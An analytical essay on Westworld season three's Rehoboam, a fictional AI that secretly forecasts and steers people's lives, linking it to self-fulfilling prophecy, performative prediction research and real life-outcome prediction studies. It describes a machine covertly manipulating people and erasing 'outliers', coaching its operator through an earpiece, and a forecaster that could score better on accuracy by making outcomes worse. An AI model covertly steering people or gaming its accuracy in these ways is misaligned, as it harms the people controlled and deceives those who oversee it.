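# Rehoboam in Westworld: an AI that secretly plans human lives, and what happens when it is exposed

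## The season, its world and its story

*Westworld* is an American science-fiction series that Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created for HBO, where it ran from 2016 to 2022. It is based on Michael Crichton's 1973 film about a theme park whose robots turn on the visitors. The third season, subtitled *The New World*, has eight episodes, broadcast from 15 March to 3 May 2020. It moves the story from the park to the cities where the visitors live. A company called Incite owns Rehoboam, an artificial intelligence that forecasts every person's life and secretly steers people to keep society stable. Dolores, an android who has escaped from the park, wants to destroy it. Partway through the season she arranges for everyone to receive their own forecast, and disorder spreads. Reviewers preferred the early episodes to the later ones, and many complained that the characters were thin.

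### What the first two seasons established

The Delos company runs Westworld and several other theme parks, and fills them with hosts, artificial people whom paying guests may befriend, rape or kill. Each host lives a loop, a storyline that repeats after every reset while the host forgets the last round. According to the *Westworld* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, hosts can vary their roles only within strict limits and cannot grasp that they live in a game. In the first season, two hosts, Dolores and Maeve, recover old memories and become conscious. The season ends with Dolores shooting Robert Ford, one of the park's two inventors, as the hosts rise against the guests. The second season reveals that Delos had been secretly recording its guests, through scanners in their hats according to the fan-compiled Westworld Wiki, in order to copy human minds into host bodies and so cheat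 death. The copies of the company's founder, James Delos, kept breaking down, 149 of them by the Wiki's count. The program in charge of the archive finally tells Dolores that the copies failed because the engineers had overestimated how complex people are, and that it takes little code to reproduce what a person will do.

Season three builds on that finding. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* reasoned that if Delos could work this out on an island, another company could do so on the mainland. Nolan made the same link in an interview quoted in Entertainmenthoek's *Volgens Jonathan Nolan en Lisa Joy wordt Westworld seizoen 3 helemaal anders*, saying that humans have loops like the hosts', "in some ways even smaller". The idea is hard to reconcile with other parts of the series. Kincaid (2021), in *When Was Westworld?*, pointed out that the copying experiment supposedly fails for years even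 though Bernard, a host with the personality of the park's dead co-inventor Arnold Weber, is already a successful copy.

### The world outside and the people in it

The Los Angeles of season three is clean, green and free of traffic jams. Nolan and Joy combined locations there with others in Singapore, and wanted the opposite of the rain-soaked city in *Blade Runner*. In the Los Angeles Times' *This season, ‘Westworld’ imagines Los Angeles in 2058* (2020), Nolan said that real dystopias "look awfully inviting" until you examine how they work. HBO's January 2020 trailer gave this world a much uglier past. The Motion Picture Association's *Westworld Season 3 Date Announced in Cryptic New Video* lists the events by date: ecological collapse in Indonesia in 2020, the assassination of an American president-elect in 2024, a thermonuclear "incident" in Paris in October 2025, and civil war in Russia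 in 2037. The disasters stop in April 2039, when a system labelled Solomon starts up.

Engerraund Serac and his brother Jean-Mi, who saw Paris destroyed when they were boys, designed Rehoboam, and Liam Dempsey Sr., a sceptical businessman, paid for it. Serac is now the richest man in the world, though almost nobody knows his name. Dempsey Sr. is dead, and his son, Liam Dempsey Jr., is the public face of Incite. He receives awards for the machine but cannot operate it.

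Caleb Nichols is at the other end of the social scale. He is a former soldier who works on a building site beside a robot and takes criminal jobs through Rico, an app that assigns thefts and kidnappings much as Uber assigns rides. He tells a friend that others call the social order a meritocracy that picks the right people for the right jobs. In a trailer described by the Motion Picture Association, he complains that the promise of a better world was a lie. Opinio Juris' *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium* (2021) notes that his phone carrier is Incite.

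The hosts who have reached this world disagree about what to do there. Dolores wants to bring down Rehoboam. Maeve wants only to get back to her daughter, a host whose mind now lives in the Sublime, a digital refuge that humans cannot enter. Bernard distrusts Dolores and tries to find out what she is planning. Dolores also smuggled several host minds out of the park, and much of the early suspense is about whose they are.

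### The eight episodes

In "Parce Domine", Dolores has become Liam's girlfriend under a false name to reach Rehoboam, but he has no access to it. His head of security, Connells, discovers her deception and prepares to kill her, but she forces him to name Serac and replaces him with a host copy. Caleb, whom Connells's men had hired through Rico, finds her wounded and helps her.

"The Winter Line" follows Maeve, who wakes in wartime Italy, works out that it is a simulation and escapes. Serac is waiting for her and wants her to stop Dolores. Bernard goes back to Westworld, repairs Ashley Stubbs, a host who used to run park security, and takes him along as a bodyguard.

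In "The Absence of Field", Caleb becomes a target on Rico because he helped Dolores. She rescues him and shows him his profile, which contains Rehoboam's record of him and its forecast of his life, and he joins her. "The Mother of Exiles" reveals that her other allies are all copies of Dolores. She has put her own mind into the hosts that replaced the Delos executive Charlotte Hale, Connells and a yakuza boss. Meanwhile, Serac wins Maeve over by promising to reunite her with her daughter.

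"Genre" alternates between Serac's memories of building the system and Dolores's escape with the captured Liam. Liam surrenders his key, the Connells copy opens Rehoboam, and each person receives their own profile. As unrest spreads after this release, Ash, one of Caleb's partners in crime, shoots Liam dead.

Serac buys control of Delos in "Decoherence". His men kill the real Hale's former partner and her son, whom the copy had grown fond of. The copy is badly burned and turns against Dolores. Bernard and Stubbs collect William, the violent old guest who owns much of Delos, from a mental hospital whose staff deserted it after the release.

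In "Passed Pawn", Dolores and Caleb travel to Mexico, where Serac keeps Solomon, an earlier version of Rehoboam, and the outliers, people whose behaviour Rehoboam cannot reliably predict or steer. Caleb learns that he is an outlier, that treatment altered his memory, and that he killed his friend Francis. Solomon gives him a plan against Serac. Maeve attacks, and Dolores sets off an electromagnetic pulse that disables Maeve, Solomon and herself.

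In "Crisis Theory", Caleb fits Dolores's mind into a new body and they carry Solomon's plan to Incite. Maeve captures Dolores. Serac connects Dolores to Rehoboam and erases her memories as he searches for the key to the guests' data, but she never had the key. Dolores's last words persuade Maeve to change sides, and Maeve shoots Serac and his men. Caleb gains control of Rehoboam and tells it to erase itself. Bernard, who has carried the key all along, comes to believe that Rehoboam had only been delaying society's collapse. He enters the Sublime to look for what should come after the collapse.

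### The year

HBO caused the confusion over when the third season takes place. During the first season it ran a website for Delos, and ScreenCrush's *Is This When HBO’s ‘Westworld’ Actually Takes Place?* reported that a date hidden on the site put the park's breakdown in 2052. The Westworld Wiki cites security footage in the show that dates Maeve's attempted escape to 15 June 2052. The second season covers a few weeks and the third opens three months later, so the third should open in autumn 2052. However, the Wiki dates the season to 2053, and Inverse places the present-day action of all three seasons in 2052 and 2053.

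Yet HBO's publicity sets the third season in 2058. The company's awards entry on Love the Work (2020) gives that year, and the season's trailer marks a "critical event" on 27 February 2058. When an interviewer from The Architect's Newspaper mentioned the year to the production designer, Howard Cummings, he answered without correcting it. TV Insider's *When Exactly Does ‘Westworld’ Season 3 Take Place?* (2019) reports that when Nolan was asked for the year at Comic-Con, he took a sip of water instead of answering.

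HBO's stated year for the season is 2058, which contradicts a date it had already put on screen. Serac's age does not show which year is right. Kincaid thought he was about ten when Paris was destroyed, which would make him roughly 37 in 2052 or 43 in 2058, but Vincent Cassel, who plays him, was in his fifties. Kincaid attributed such mismatches to carelessness and added that the episodes make little of the date. Caleb orders Rehoboam erased about thirteen years after Solomon's start in 2039 if the season is set in 2052, or about nineteen years after if it is set in 2058, so most adults in the season can remember a time before the system in either case.

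### Saul, David, Solomon, Rehoboam

Rehoboam is the last in a series of builds. "Genre" names the earlier ones as Saul, David and Solomon, following the order of the kings in the Hebrew Bible. Saul was the first king of a united Israel, David followed him, and David's son Solomon built the temple in Jerusalem, as The Daily Dot summarises. Solomon's son Rehoboam treated the northern tribes harshly, and they rebelled, leaving him only the smaller kingdom of Judah. The name suits the machine because its subjects also revolt.

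Nolan has nevertheless said that the name has "nothing to do with the biblical reference". He told Insider that it pays homage to *Stand on Zanzibar*, John Brunner's 1968 novel about an overcrowded world, in which the General Technics corporation keeps its computer, Shalmaneser, in the lobby. Rehoboam likewise stands in Incite's lobby. Nolan reasoned that a company could let schoolchildren walk around the machine as good public relations, since they could not learn what it does by looking at it. Selcke, in *Westworld*, an article on the site Winter Is Coming that quotes the interview, did not quite accept the denial. He suggested that the series took from Brunner both the machine and the habit of naming computers after ancient kings (Shalmaneser was a king of Assyria). That seems right, since the homage explains why the machine is in the lobby but not why the series uses four biblical names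 in the correct order.

Shalmaneser advises its owners in the novel and, unlike Rehoboam, does not secretly govern anyone. General Technics uses it to assess a scheme for developing Beninia, a poor African country. The scheme stalls because the computer rejects as impossible the data showing that Beninians almost never fight or kill. A sociologist, Chad Mulligan, gets the computer working again by telling it to assume some unknown influence that would explain the data, and the influence turns out to be an inherited scent that calms aggression. Some people do not fit either computer's model, but Serac locks them up instead of changing the model's assumptions as Mulligan does.

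Nolan's earlier series, *Person of Interest*, was also about a machine that makes predictions, a government computer that used emails and surveillance cameras to foresee acts of terrorism. Kincaid thought season three brought the same obsessions to *Westworld*.

### Incite as a real company

HBO began promoting the season in November 2019 with a one-minute commercial for Incite that featured none of the regular cast. Jefferson Mays, as Liam Dempsey Sr., promised that data analysis would save the climate and improve the viewer's life, and that "the only choice you'll have to make is us". Vice noted that the commercial directed viewers to a working website where they could request a demonstration. The site also included an explanation of a fictional Privacy Act of 2039.

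The same month, Incite appeared as a leading sponsor of Wired25, a technology conference in San Francisco. HBO wrote in its awards entry that people there took Incite for a real start-up. In January 2020, HBO's team held a series of dinners for about 200 journalists and other guests at CES, the consumer electronics fair. The team had researched the guests online beforehand. It seated them by what they had in common and served them dishes they had not ordered. Actors, some posing as fellow diners, worked from more than 600 pages of script and brought up details such as a guest's recent wedding or childhood trip. Instead of a bill, each guest received a prediction of their own future.

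A guest wrote in Input that the registration form had a space for Twitter and Instagram names, and that the details the actors mentioned, such as a new job and a trip to France and Italy, were things the guest had already posted. HBO later claimed that many guests had deleted their social media profiles, but it was competing for an advertising prize at the time. HBO followed the event with a web app in March. *HBO creates data privacy app to promote new season of Westworld* (Lim, 2020) described how the app took an Instagram username, read the account's public captions, locations and followers, and returned advice on how to live.

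## How Rehoboam predicts a life and then shapes it

HBO used details that guests had already posted online for its dinners at CES, but the fictional founders of Incite had far more data. In "The Absence of Field", Dolores tells Caleb that they fed the machine everyone's raw data before there were privacy laws, as SlashFilm's *What Happened This Week On 'Westworld' Season 3* recounts. The Ringer (2020) quotes her list of the data: "every purchase, job search, doctor visit, romantic choice, call, text". But the Privacy Act of 2039 cannot have ended the collection, because Rehoboam still revises its forecasts as events happen.

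### From raw data to closed doors

Serac and his brother tried their machine on financial markets before they tried it on people. *Westworld y el canon conservador* (Barría-Rodríguez, 2021) takes this order of events from Serac's own account in "Genre". Markets are a convenient first test because the next day's prices show whether a forecast was right. According to the Westworld Wiki, in 2039 an early build of Solomon accurately worked out the events of the previous few decades from historical data. Reproducing the past is easier than forecasting, because designers can keep adjusting a model until it fits what they know happened. But this was still a cleaner test than any Rehoboam could pass later, because no machine was steering the people Solomon had to predict.

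Dolores says that Incite used its records to build a "mirror world", which reviewers interpreted differently. Britt, in *'Westworld' is teasing another surprise Host, but it's not who you think*, took it to be a database of how people's lives will probably end up. MEAWW's *'Westworld' Season 3 Episode 3* (2020) described a simulation. The difference matters for steering lives because a database of likely outcomes could show that a man will probably die young, but a planner deciding what to do about him also needs to know what would happen if he found a better job or got married. That takes a model that can run the alternatives. The season's dialogue suggests a simulation. Liam talks of wanting to "chart a course for every single person", and Serac recalls that the world broke down in every projection he and his brother ran.

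Once Rehoboam has a likely path for each person, it sorts people by whether they are worth the investment. According to CBR, children with apparent potential get breaks and promotions, while the system holds back those it rates as a waste of time or money. A later CBR article about "Genre" adds that people get jobs only where this benefits the planned future. In Caleb's case, most of the steering that viewers see happens through employers, who all rely on the same assessments. Many people also wear a Drip, an implant in the roof of the mouth that adjusts hormone levels and can be used as a cruder means of control. Two men who capture Caleb take over his Drip and almost stop his heart. But Caleb normally leaves it switched off, and doing so does not improve his prospects.

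Rehoboam also checks whether events follow its plan. In the first episode, a circular display appears between scenes with short alerts, which Den of Geek took to be Rehoboam's internal reports. Heavy (2020) listed a divergence in Beihai, China, "elevated scrutiny" in London and an anomaly in Los Angeles. Serac has the same display on his wristwatch, and Barría-Rodríguez compares it to an eclipse in which the sun and moon line up while the world is in balance. The balance fails when Dolores releases Incite's data and starts to return when Serac takes over Delos. Forecasts for individuals change just as quickly. In episode three, while killers are hunting Caleb, the host copy of Connells tells Dolores that Incite has considerably lowered its forecast of Caleb's life expectancy.

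Rehoboam's monitoring is oddly patchy for a system that is supposed to cover everyone. In her essay *Deus Ex*, the critic Abigail Nussbaum pointed out that Dolores has a long shootout and car chase across a major city in the first episode without attracting the police. She also noticed that, according to Rehoboam's analysis, the real Charlotte Hale would never have recorded a message for her son in the middle of a crisis, although an earlier flashback shows her doing exactly that. Serac relies on this false prediction to conclude that Hale is a host, which she is by then. Nussbaum could not tell whether the contradiction was a plot hole or a sign that the analysis was worthless.

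### Caleb's profile

Dolores shows Caleb his profile in two places, a diner and a pier. According to the Westworld Wiki, Denise Thé, who wrote the episode, compared these scenes to *A Christmas Carol*, with the diner representing the past and the pier representing the future.

The diner is where Caleb's mother, who had schizophrenia, abandoned him when he was eight, or six in The Spool's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 3 Recap*. She entered an institution some months later. Caleb goes back every year on the anniversary. Dolores orders the meal he had the day his mother left him, down to the number of cherries in his strawberry milkshake, and hands him a transcript of what he said to the waitress. The record also covers the clothes he was wearing and the food he vomited. Nobody could have known at the time that this conversation would be useful, so Incite's data must include recordings of ordinary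 people on ordinary-looking days.

At the pier, Dolores tells Caleb that Rehoboam predicts he will kill himself there in 10 to 12 years. The Wiki traces the prediction to his history of depression and his mother's illness. Den of Geek added that he is an unmarried veteran, probably with post-traumatic stress disorder, who often visits the spot. His profile gives him low social and marital scores and includes the line "Marriage not recommended". The only work open to him is manual labour or a job that involves carrying a gun.

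These restrictions follow from the forecast. An employer has little reason to train a man who is expected to be dead in ten years, and a planner who expects his death may also want to keep him from marrying and having children. But the restrictions also feed back into the forecast. If Den of Geek is right about the inputs, Rehoboam treats Caleb's single status as a suicide risk factor, then uses that risk as a reason to keep him single. The same could be true of his work, since years of dead-end jobs are unlikely to help a man with depression.

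Dolores says of the people who refuse Caleb that "by not investing, they ensure the outcome". "Ensure" is too strong if meant literally, because a man without prospects is at greater risk but is not certain to die. CBR's article on "Genre" went further and claimed that the machine actively works to bring such a suicide about. Dolores's speech does not support that, because she describes a system that gives up on Caleb and accepts his death, not one that tries to cause it.

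Caleb's profile predicts his death at a particular pier within a two-year window, a precision that is also hard to reconcile with his being an outlier. Perhaps his reconditioning made him predictable, or perhaps the forecast was never as good as it looked. Once he has seen it, Caleb departs from it by joining Dolores's revolution instead of taking the money she offers him to run away.

### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

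The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave this kind of forecast its usual name, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defined it as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the belief true. He imagined a healthy bank in 1932 that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. He also warned that self-fulfilling prophecies produce a "reign of error", because the prophet can point to what happened as proof of having been right all along.

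Merton's main example is closer to Caleb's situation. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers were strikebreakers. The excluded workers were shut out of most jobs, so they found it hard to refuse work that employers offered during a strike. Merton argued that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because Black strikebreaking had almost disappeared in industries where the unions had started to admit Black members. He made a similar argument about schools. Officials who believed that Black children were inferior spent little on their education and later cited the shortage of Black graduates as evidence. In Mississippi, the average white pupil received five times as much public money as the average Black pupil. Dolores makes the same argument as Merton when she complains that nobody will invest in Caleb.

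*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) records that later writers rediscovered the idea under other names, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, but the forecast about Caleb may have been accurate from the first day, because Rehoboam could have calculated his risk on the assumption that employers would turn him away. It is therefore more useful to call a prediction self-fulfilling whenever it comes true because people or institutions act on it.

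An example with invented numbers shows why this is so hard to detect. Suppose men like Caleb have a 10% risk of suicide over the next decade if an employer hires them and a 30% risk if every employer refuses them. Employers refuse anyone with a forecast above 20%. Two groups of such men, with 1,000 in each, are alike in everything that affects their risk, but a quirk in the records leads the system to forecast 10% for the men in the first group and 30% for those in the second. Employers hire the first group and refuse the second. Over the decade, about 100 men in the first group and about 300 in the second die by suicide.

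Both forecasts have come true, but there was no difference between the men, and the refusals caused about 200 deaths. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the deaths would wrongly conclude that the system is very good at telling safe men from vulnerable ones. The auditor cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the system foresaw the harm or caused it.

The original forecasts do not need to be exactly right for later ones to match the results. If the system first puts a man's risk of death at 22%, employers refuse to hire him and his real risk becomes 30%. When engineers update the system with the results, the forecast for such men rises to 30% and stays there. If the system first puts his risk at 18%, employers hire him, his real risk is 10%, and the forecast falls to match. A difference of four percentage points in the original forecast, which could come from a clerical error, therefore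 triples his risk of death.

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues described this problem in general mathematical terms and called it performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that machine learning normally assumes a model's predictions don't change the world that produces the data. Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption. If θ stands for a model's settings, then D(θ) is the pattern of outcomes that arises once people act on its predictions. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on D(θ), the outcomes it has helped to produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a loop in which engineers fit a model, use it, and find that the data have shifted in response.

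A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on D(θ) gives back the same θ. In the hiring example, 10% and 30% are both stable forecasts for the same man. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if outcomes respond only mildly to changes in the model and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. The employers' rule breaks the first condition, because a tiny change in the forecast around 20% triples a man's risk. This is why he can have two stable forecasts.

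Suppose instead that a charity helps every man with a forecast above 20%, and that the risk is 10% with help and 30% without it. If the system forecasts 30% for a man, he gets help and his risk drops to 10%. If it forecasts 10%, he gets no help and his risk is 30%, so neither forecast comes true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions a familiar case in medicine, where doctors want a timely prediction of a disease so that they can prevent it. A system that used Caleb's forecast to help him could therefore look less accurate than one that used it to deny him help.

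Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions affect the outcome, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. The charity example gives some idea of how this can happen. A forecaster could toss a coin for each man to decide whether to give him a figure just above or just below 20%. Half the men would get help and 10% of them would die, while 30% of the other half would die without it. The overall death rate would be 20%, almost exactly as forecast, but half the men would have gone without help because of a coin toss.

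Rewarding a system for accuracy could make matters worse. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens, counting a death as 1 and survival as 0. If the forecast equals the true risk p, the average error is p × (1 − p). For a hired man with a 10% risk, that is 0.09. If refusal raised the risk to 95%, the error for a refused man would be only 0.0475, because his death would be nearly certain. A machine rewarded only for accuracy would therefore score better if employers refused everyone. Serac built Rehoboam for a different goal, keeping society stable, but people with few options are also easier to plan for.

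Ordinary records may not show whether a forecast caused its own outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a forecast as a possible cause, so facts about a person can affect the outcome both directly and through the forecast. These two effects may be hard to separate because the system calculates the forecast from those same facts. An experiment could separate them if some employers hired a random selection of the men with 30% forecasts. If only 10% of those men died, refusals to hire must have been responsible for the other 20 percentage points. The unions that admitted Black workers unintentionally ran something like this experiment. MEAWW observed that nobody in Caleb's world runs one, because every company follows the system and none will take a chance on him.

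### Nussbaum's objections

Nussbaum recognised the self-fulfilling prophecy in Dolores's account but thought the writers had not worked out its other consequences. If the system holds back people with bad forecasts, people who have done well should open their profiles and find only good news. No character points this out. Barría-Rodríguez assumes that something like this did happen, writing that the productive half of humanity received no bad news after the release and that Dolores's revolution begins with the losers.

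The psychiatrist who treats William does not fit that reading easily. She holds a senior post at an expensive hospital, even though her profile predicts that she will probably abuse prescription drugs and sleep with her patients. Nussbaum asked how anyone with that profile could have got into medical school. The system is less than 20 years old, so a mid-career doctor could have begun her training before any machine was choosing students. Her forecast may also have worsened since then, as Caleb's did within a single episode. Neither answer explains why the hospital kept her on when employers will not give Caleb anything but manual or armed work. Rehoboam might tolerate misconduct that harms a few patients without threatening public order, but nothing in the season confirms this.

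Nussbaum's most serious complaint is that the show, by leaving out the winners, avoids asking whether Rehoboam's sorting is any less fair than a society in which privilege depends on people's skin colour or their parents' wealth. Dolores tells Caleb that before the system "a man like you might've had a chance", but the season gives no evidence of how men like him fared in the 2020s and 2030s. Some may have done worse, because a machine that looks for promise in every child could pick out a gifted child in a poor district whom teachers and employers would have overlooked.

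Caleb's profile, however, suggests that Rehoboam does not remove the old unfairness. His mother's schizophrenia counts against him, though he could control it no more than her income. Even when many employers share a prejudice, some do not, so a man refused by five may be hired by the sixth. If all six consult the same forecast, the sixth will refuse him too. Rehoboam could therefore be fairer to most people than the system it replaced and still be worse for those at the bottom, who have nowhere else to apply and cannot dispute a forecast they do not know exists.

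She was also puzzled that a world run by one AI to protect humanity had so much inequality, poor access to healthcare and continuing wars. She suggested two explanations the show could have used, both of which would fit Caleb: an unequal society may be easier to control, and armies give violent young men with few prospects somewhere to go.

### How well researchers can predict real lives

The best-known attempt to predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, which oversampled children of unmarried mothers. Researchers interviewed more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years. In 2017 the organisers gave competing teams the data from birth to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had gone through material hardship.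 The teams submitted 160 models, and all of them did poorly, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

The usual score for such predictions is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that in the results the organisers published in 2020, even the best models scored only about 0.2 for several outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables chosen by an expert.

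A team of 16 researchers later went back to 40 of the families to find out why, and carried out 114 interviews with 73 people. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), distinguishes irreducible error, which no model could remove with the data available, from learning error, which arises when a model fails to learn all it could from that data. Better algorithms could reduce only Rehoboam's learning error.

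In 2023 a Danish team tried a different method with life2vec. It represents a person's life as a sequence of recorded events, much as a sentence is a sequence of words, and applies a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The team used data from Denmark's national registers to predict, among other things, who would die within the next few years. Of the real systems discussed here, life2vec most resembles Rehoboam, both in its data and in its prediction of deaths.

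A contest in the Netherlands has since tested a version of life2vec against other methods (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers covering about six million people, with records back to the mid-1990s. Others used a detailed survey in which the outcome was known for only 1,382 people. The organisers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of actual parents a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who had a child. A perfect score is 1.

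The best model using the registers combined many decision trees and scored 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked out went on to have one. The adapted life2vec and a large language model, which use much newer techniques, each scored 0.57. The best survey model scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier, but the survey model still scored 0.63 after Sivak and colleagues corrected for this. The survey had the great advantage of asking people whether they intended to have children, and a model using only those answers scored 0.64. Incite's records of purchases and doctor's visits might miss such intentions too, although its recordings of private conversations would presumably capture many of them.

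Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the difficulty was due to chance. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and luck affected births. Luck included how many months a couple takes to conceive and whether a pregnancy survives. A model given everything except the luck could score only between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register data, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. Better data and methods could therefore still improve considerably on 0.59. But adding more people of the same kind would not help much, since the register model barely improved after the first 100,000.

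In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues released the broadest test so far, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They studied the same American families but predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 instead of six, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. A model that used a single fact about each family typically had an R² only 0.01 lower. The most predictable outcomes were mostly those that change slowly or follow a regular course, such as whether the parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

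These results do not show what the strongest current AI could do. Cantrell and colleagues kept to methods that were already common in standard software when they began, and the Dutch contest took place in 2024. Newer work relies more on language models. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) turned official records into written life histories and found that language models could use them effectively to predict who would move house. For *LifeSentence* (2026), Liu, Xi and colleagues trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on survey histories. Users can ask it in plain English how a given childhood might lead to a given old age, which is a small step towards the alternatives that a mirror world would have to simulate.

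Caleb's forecast is still far more ambitious than anything in these studies. The American researchers predicted outcomes six years ahead and the Dutch researchers three, while Rehoboam predicts the manner and place of a death 10 to 12 years away. *Predictability of Complex Systems* notes that a longer gap allows more time for shocks that no data could have recorded. Suicide is also much rarer than having a child, and the paper adds that rare events are especially hard to model.

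Rehoboam has an advantage over all of these researchers because its forecasts help decide what happens. Cantrell and colleagues had to guess a family's income from old interviews, but Incite could predict much of Caleb's future income simply because employers will offer him only the jobs his profile allows.

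## Serac's case for the system, and what it did to outliers

Serac does not pretend that Rehoboam only makes predictions. In "The Winter Line" he tells Maeve that most of humanity has been a wretched gang stumbling from one catastrophe to the next, and that history now has an author for the first time. He never sets out his whole case in one place, but his speeches across the season add up to four claims:

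1. Left alone, humanity will destroy itself.
2. Rehoboam's guidance prevents this.
3. Nothing gentler would work.
4. Survival matters more than people's freedom to direct their own lives, and more than what outliers suffer.

Anyone who accepts all four will find it hard to object to Rehoboam. The season offers some evidence for each, but most of it comes from Serac or his machines.

### The forecasts of collapse

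Serac's conviction goes back to the "thermonuclear incident" in Paris, which CBR dates to 9 October 2025. According to the Westworld Wiki, he and his brother Jean-Mi were playing in a field outside the city when men in hazard suits came to get them, and he turned round to see a mushroom cloud. Serac thought God had abandoned them. Jean-Mi answered that God had never existed, and the brothers decided to build a god. As Serac tells this story in "Genre", the screen shows a bombed city, crowds fighting the police, a hurricane and demonstrators at a burning barricade.

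These are very different dangers, and the demonstrators may even have been trying to put something right. Nobody in the season explains what destroyed Paris, which is one reason Faucheux's *Review of WESTWORLD, Seasons 2-3* calls Serac's plot "cartoonish at best". The cause matters to Serac's argument. If a stored weapon went off by accident, the remedy is better safeguards, and if a government fired it, the remedy is disarmament or deterrence. A machine that watches every individual is the obvious answer only if a few individuals were to blame. Humanity also survived the next thirteen and a half years with no machine in charge, until Solomon's first run on 17 April 2039, although those years included a civil war in Russia.

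Serac's main evidence is therefore the projections. According to Kotaku Australia, humanity eventually destroyed itself whatever course the brothers charted. In the finale, Serac has Rehoboam show Caleb another projection. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Ending Explained* gives mass deaths over the next 6 to 10 years, then population collapses, then the end of humanity within 50 to 125 years. Looper's *Westworld Recap* gives a population collapse in 23 years and the end of civilisation 25 to 100 years after that. This puts the end 48 to 123 years after the finale, nearly the same as Den of Geek's range.

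This projection supports less than Serac thinks. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that switching Rehoboam off now is risky, not that he had to build it. It describes what will happen if Caleb carries out Solomon's plan, which Den of Geek takes to mean removing Rehoboam and leaving people to act on their own. Caleb would be doing so while cities burn, in a society that has relied on the machine for well over a decade. Similarly, a patient who suddenly stops taking a sedative after many years may become dangerously ill, even if he never needed the drug.

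The forecast of collapse also can't be checked, unlike the brothers' early forecasts of financial markets. Solomon's projections ended in collapse too, but they add little independent support because the same brothers built both machines. According to The Daily Dot, Dolores tells Caleb that Solomon had developed anomalies and had, in a sense, inherited some of Jean-Mi's schizophrenic ways of thinking.

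Serac can also read almost any outcome as support for his view. He can take quiet years as evidence that the system works, and riots after the release as evidence that people cannot do without it. Merton called this problem a "reign of error". The forecast of disaster if Rehoboam loses control also comes from Rehoboam itself, and Serac cannot judge it independently because Rehoboam tells him what to say through an earpiece.

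None of this makes the forecast false. Looper treats the season four war, which leaves very few humans alive, as proof that Rehoboam was right. But a host copy of William starts that war after the host copy of Hale has remade the world to suit herself, which is very different from humanity destroying itself when left alone.

### Prevention or delay

Solomon gives the best testimony that the system worked. In "Passed Pawn" it says that the world collapsed in all its projections until the programme to remove outliers began, and that crime, hunger and want then fell worldwide. HBO's list of disasters, which stops in 2039, also suggests that the system worked. But there is no world without Rehoboam to compare this one with, and nobody in the season checks Solomon's figures.

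The world shown on screen is less impressive. TV Tropes notes that Caleb robs cash machines to help pay for his mother's treatment. Faucheux observed that the police work as mercenaries and that killers seem to face no consequences. Crime fell, but robbery and kidnapping continued as jobs that the system's operators could assign through Rico, which Solomon reveals they created to regulate crime.

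Serac could reply that he only promised survival, and Barría-Rodríguez notes that he never says he wants a world without classes, rivalries or suffering. That is a fair defence against the complaint about poverty, but it works less well for war. According to the Westworld Wiki, Serac tells Liam Dempsey Sr. that Rehoboam would usually send outliers away to die, in war or by other means. If so, the fighting that continued under Rehoboam was partly a way to get rid of outliers.

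Bernard raises a different objection in the finale, when he tells Stubbs that the collapse was always going to happen and that "Serac and his brother were just stalling it". Den of Geek compares Rehoboam to the Dutch boy with his finger in the dike. It is not clear how Bernard knows this, but he and Solomon could both be right if removing outliers delayed the collapse but left its causes in place.

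Bernard's "just" is too dismissive, though. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the yearly risk of collapse is 3% without Rehoboam and 0.5% with it. The average wait for a collapse, one divided by the yearly risk, then rises from about 33 years to 200. The chance of getting through a century rises from about 5% (0.97^100) to about 61% (0.995^100). Any fixed risk above zero eventually leads to collapse, so Rehoboam would only be delaying it, but the delay would let billions of people live out their lives who otherwise would not.

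Delaying collapse does less good if the danger grows in the meantime, like water rising behind a dike, or if nobody uses the extra time. The season never shows Serac working on the causes of collapse so that he can one day retire the machine. He keeps finding and removing new outliers, which Barría-Rodríguez calls a permanent counterrevolution. If Bernard is right, Serac has delayed the collapse without making humanity safe, and more people have to disappear for as long as the system runs.

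### What Serac did to outliers

In Solomon's account of how the programme began, its projections did not fit the data on outliers, so the data had to change. Unlike Mulligan in Brunner's novel, Serac kept the model and chose to change the people the data described.

Serac also equated unpredictability with danger. Barría-Rodríguez's list of outliers includes murderers and extremists, but also addicts, poor people, people with schizophrenia and people who ask the powerful too many questions. The Daily Dot reports that the system files them under U for "Undesirables" and usually marks them as dead or missing.

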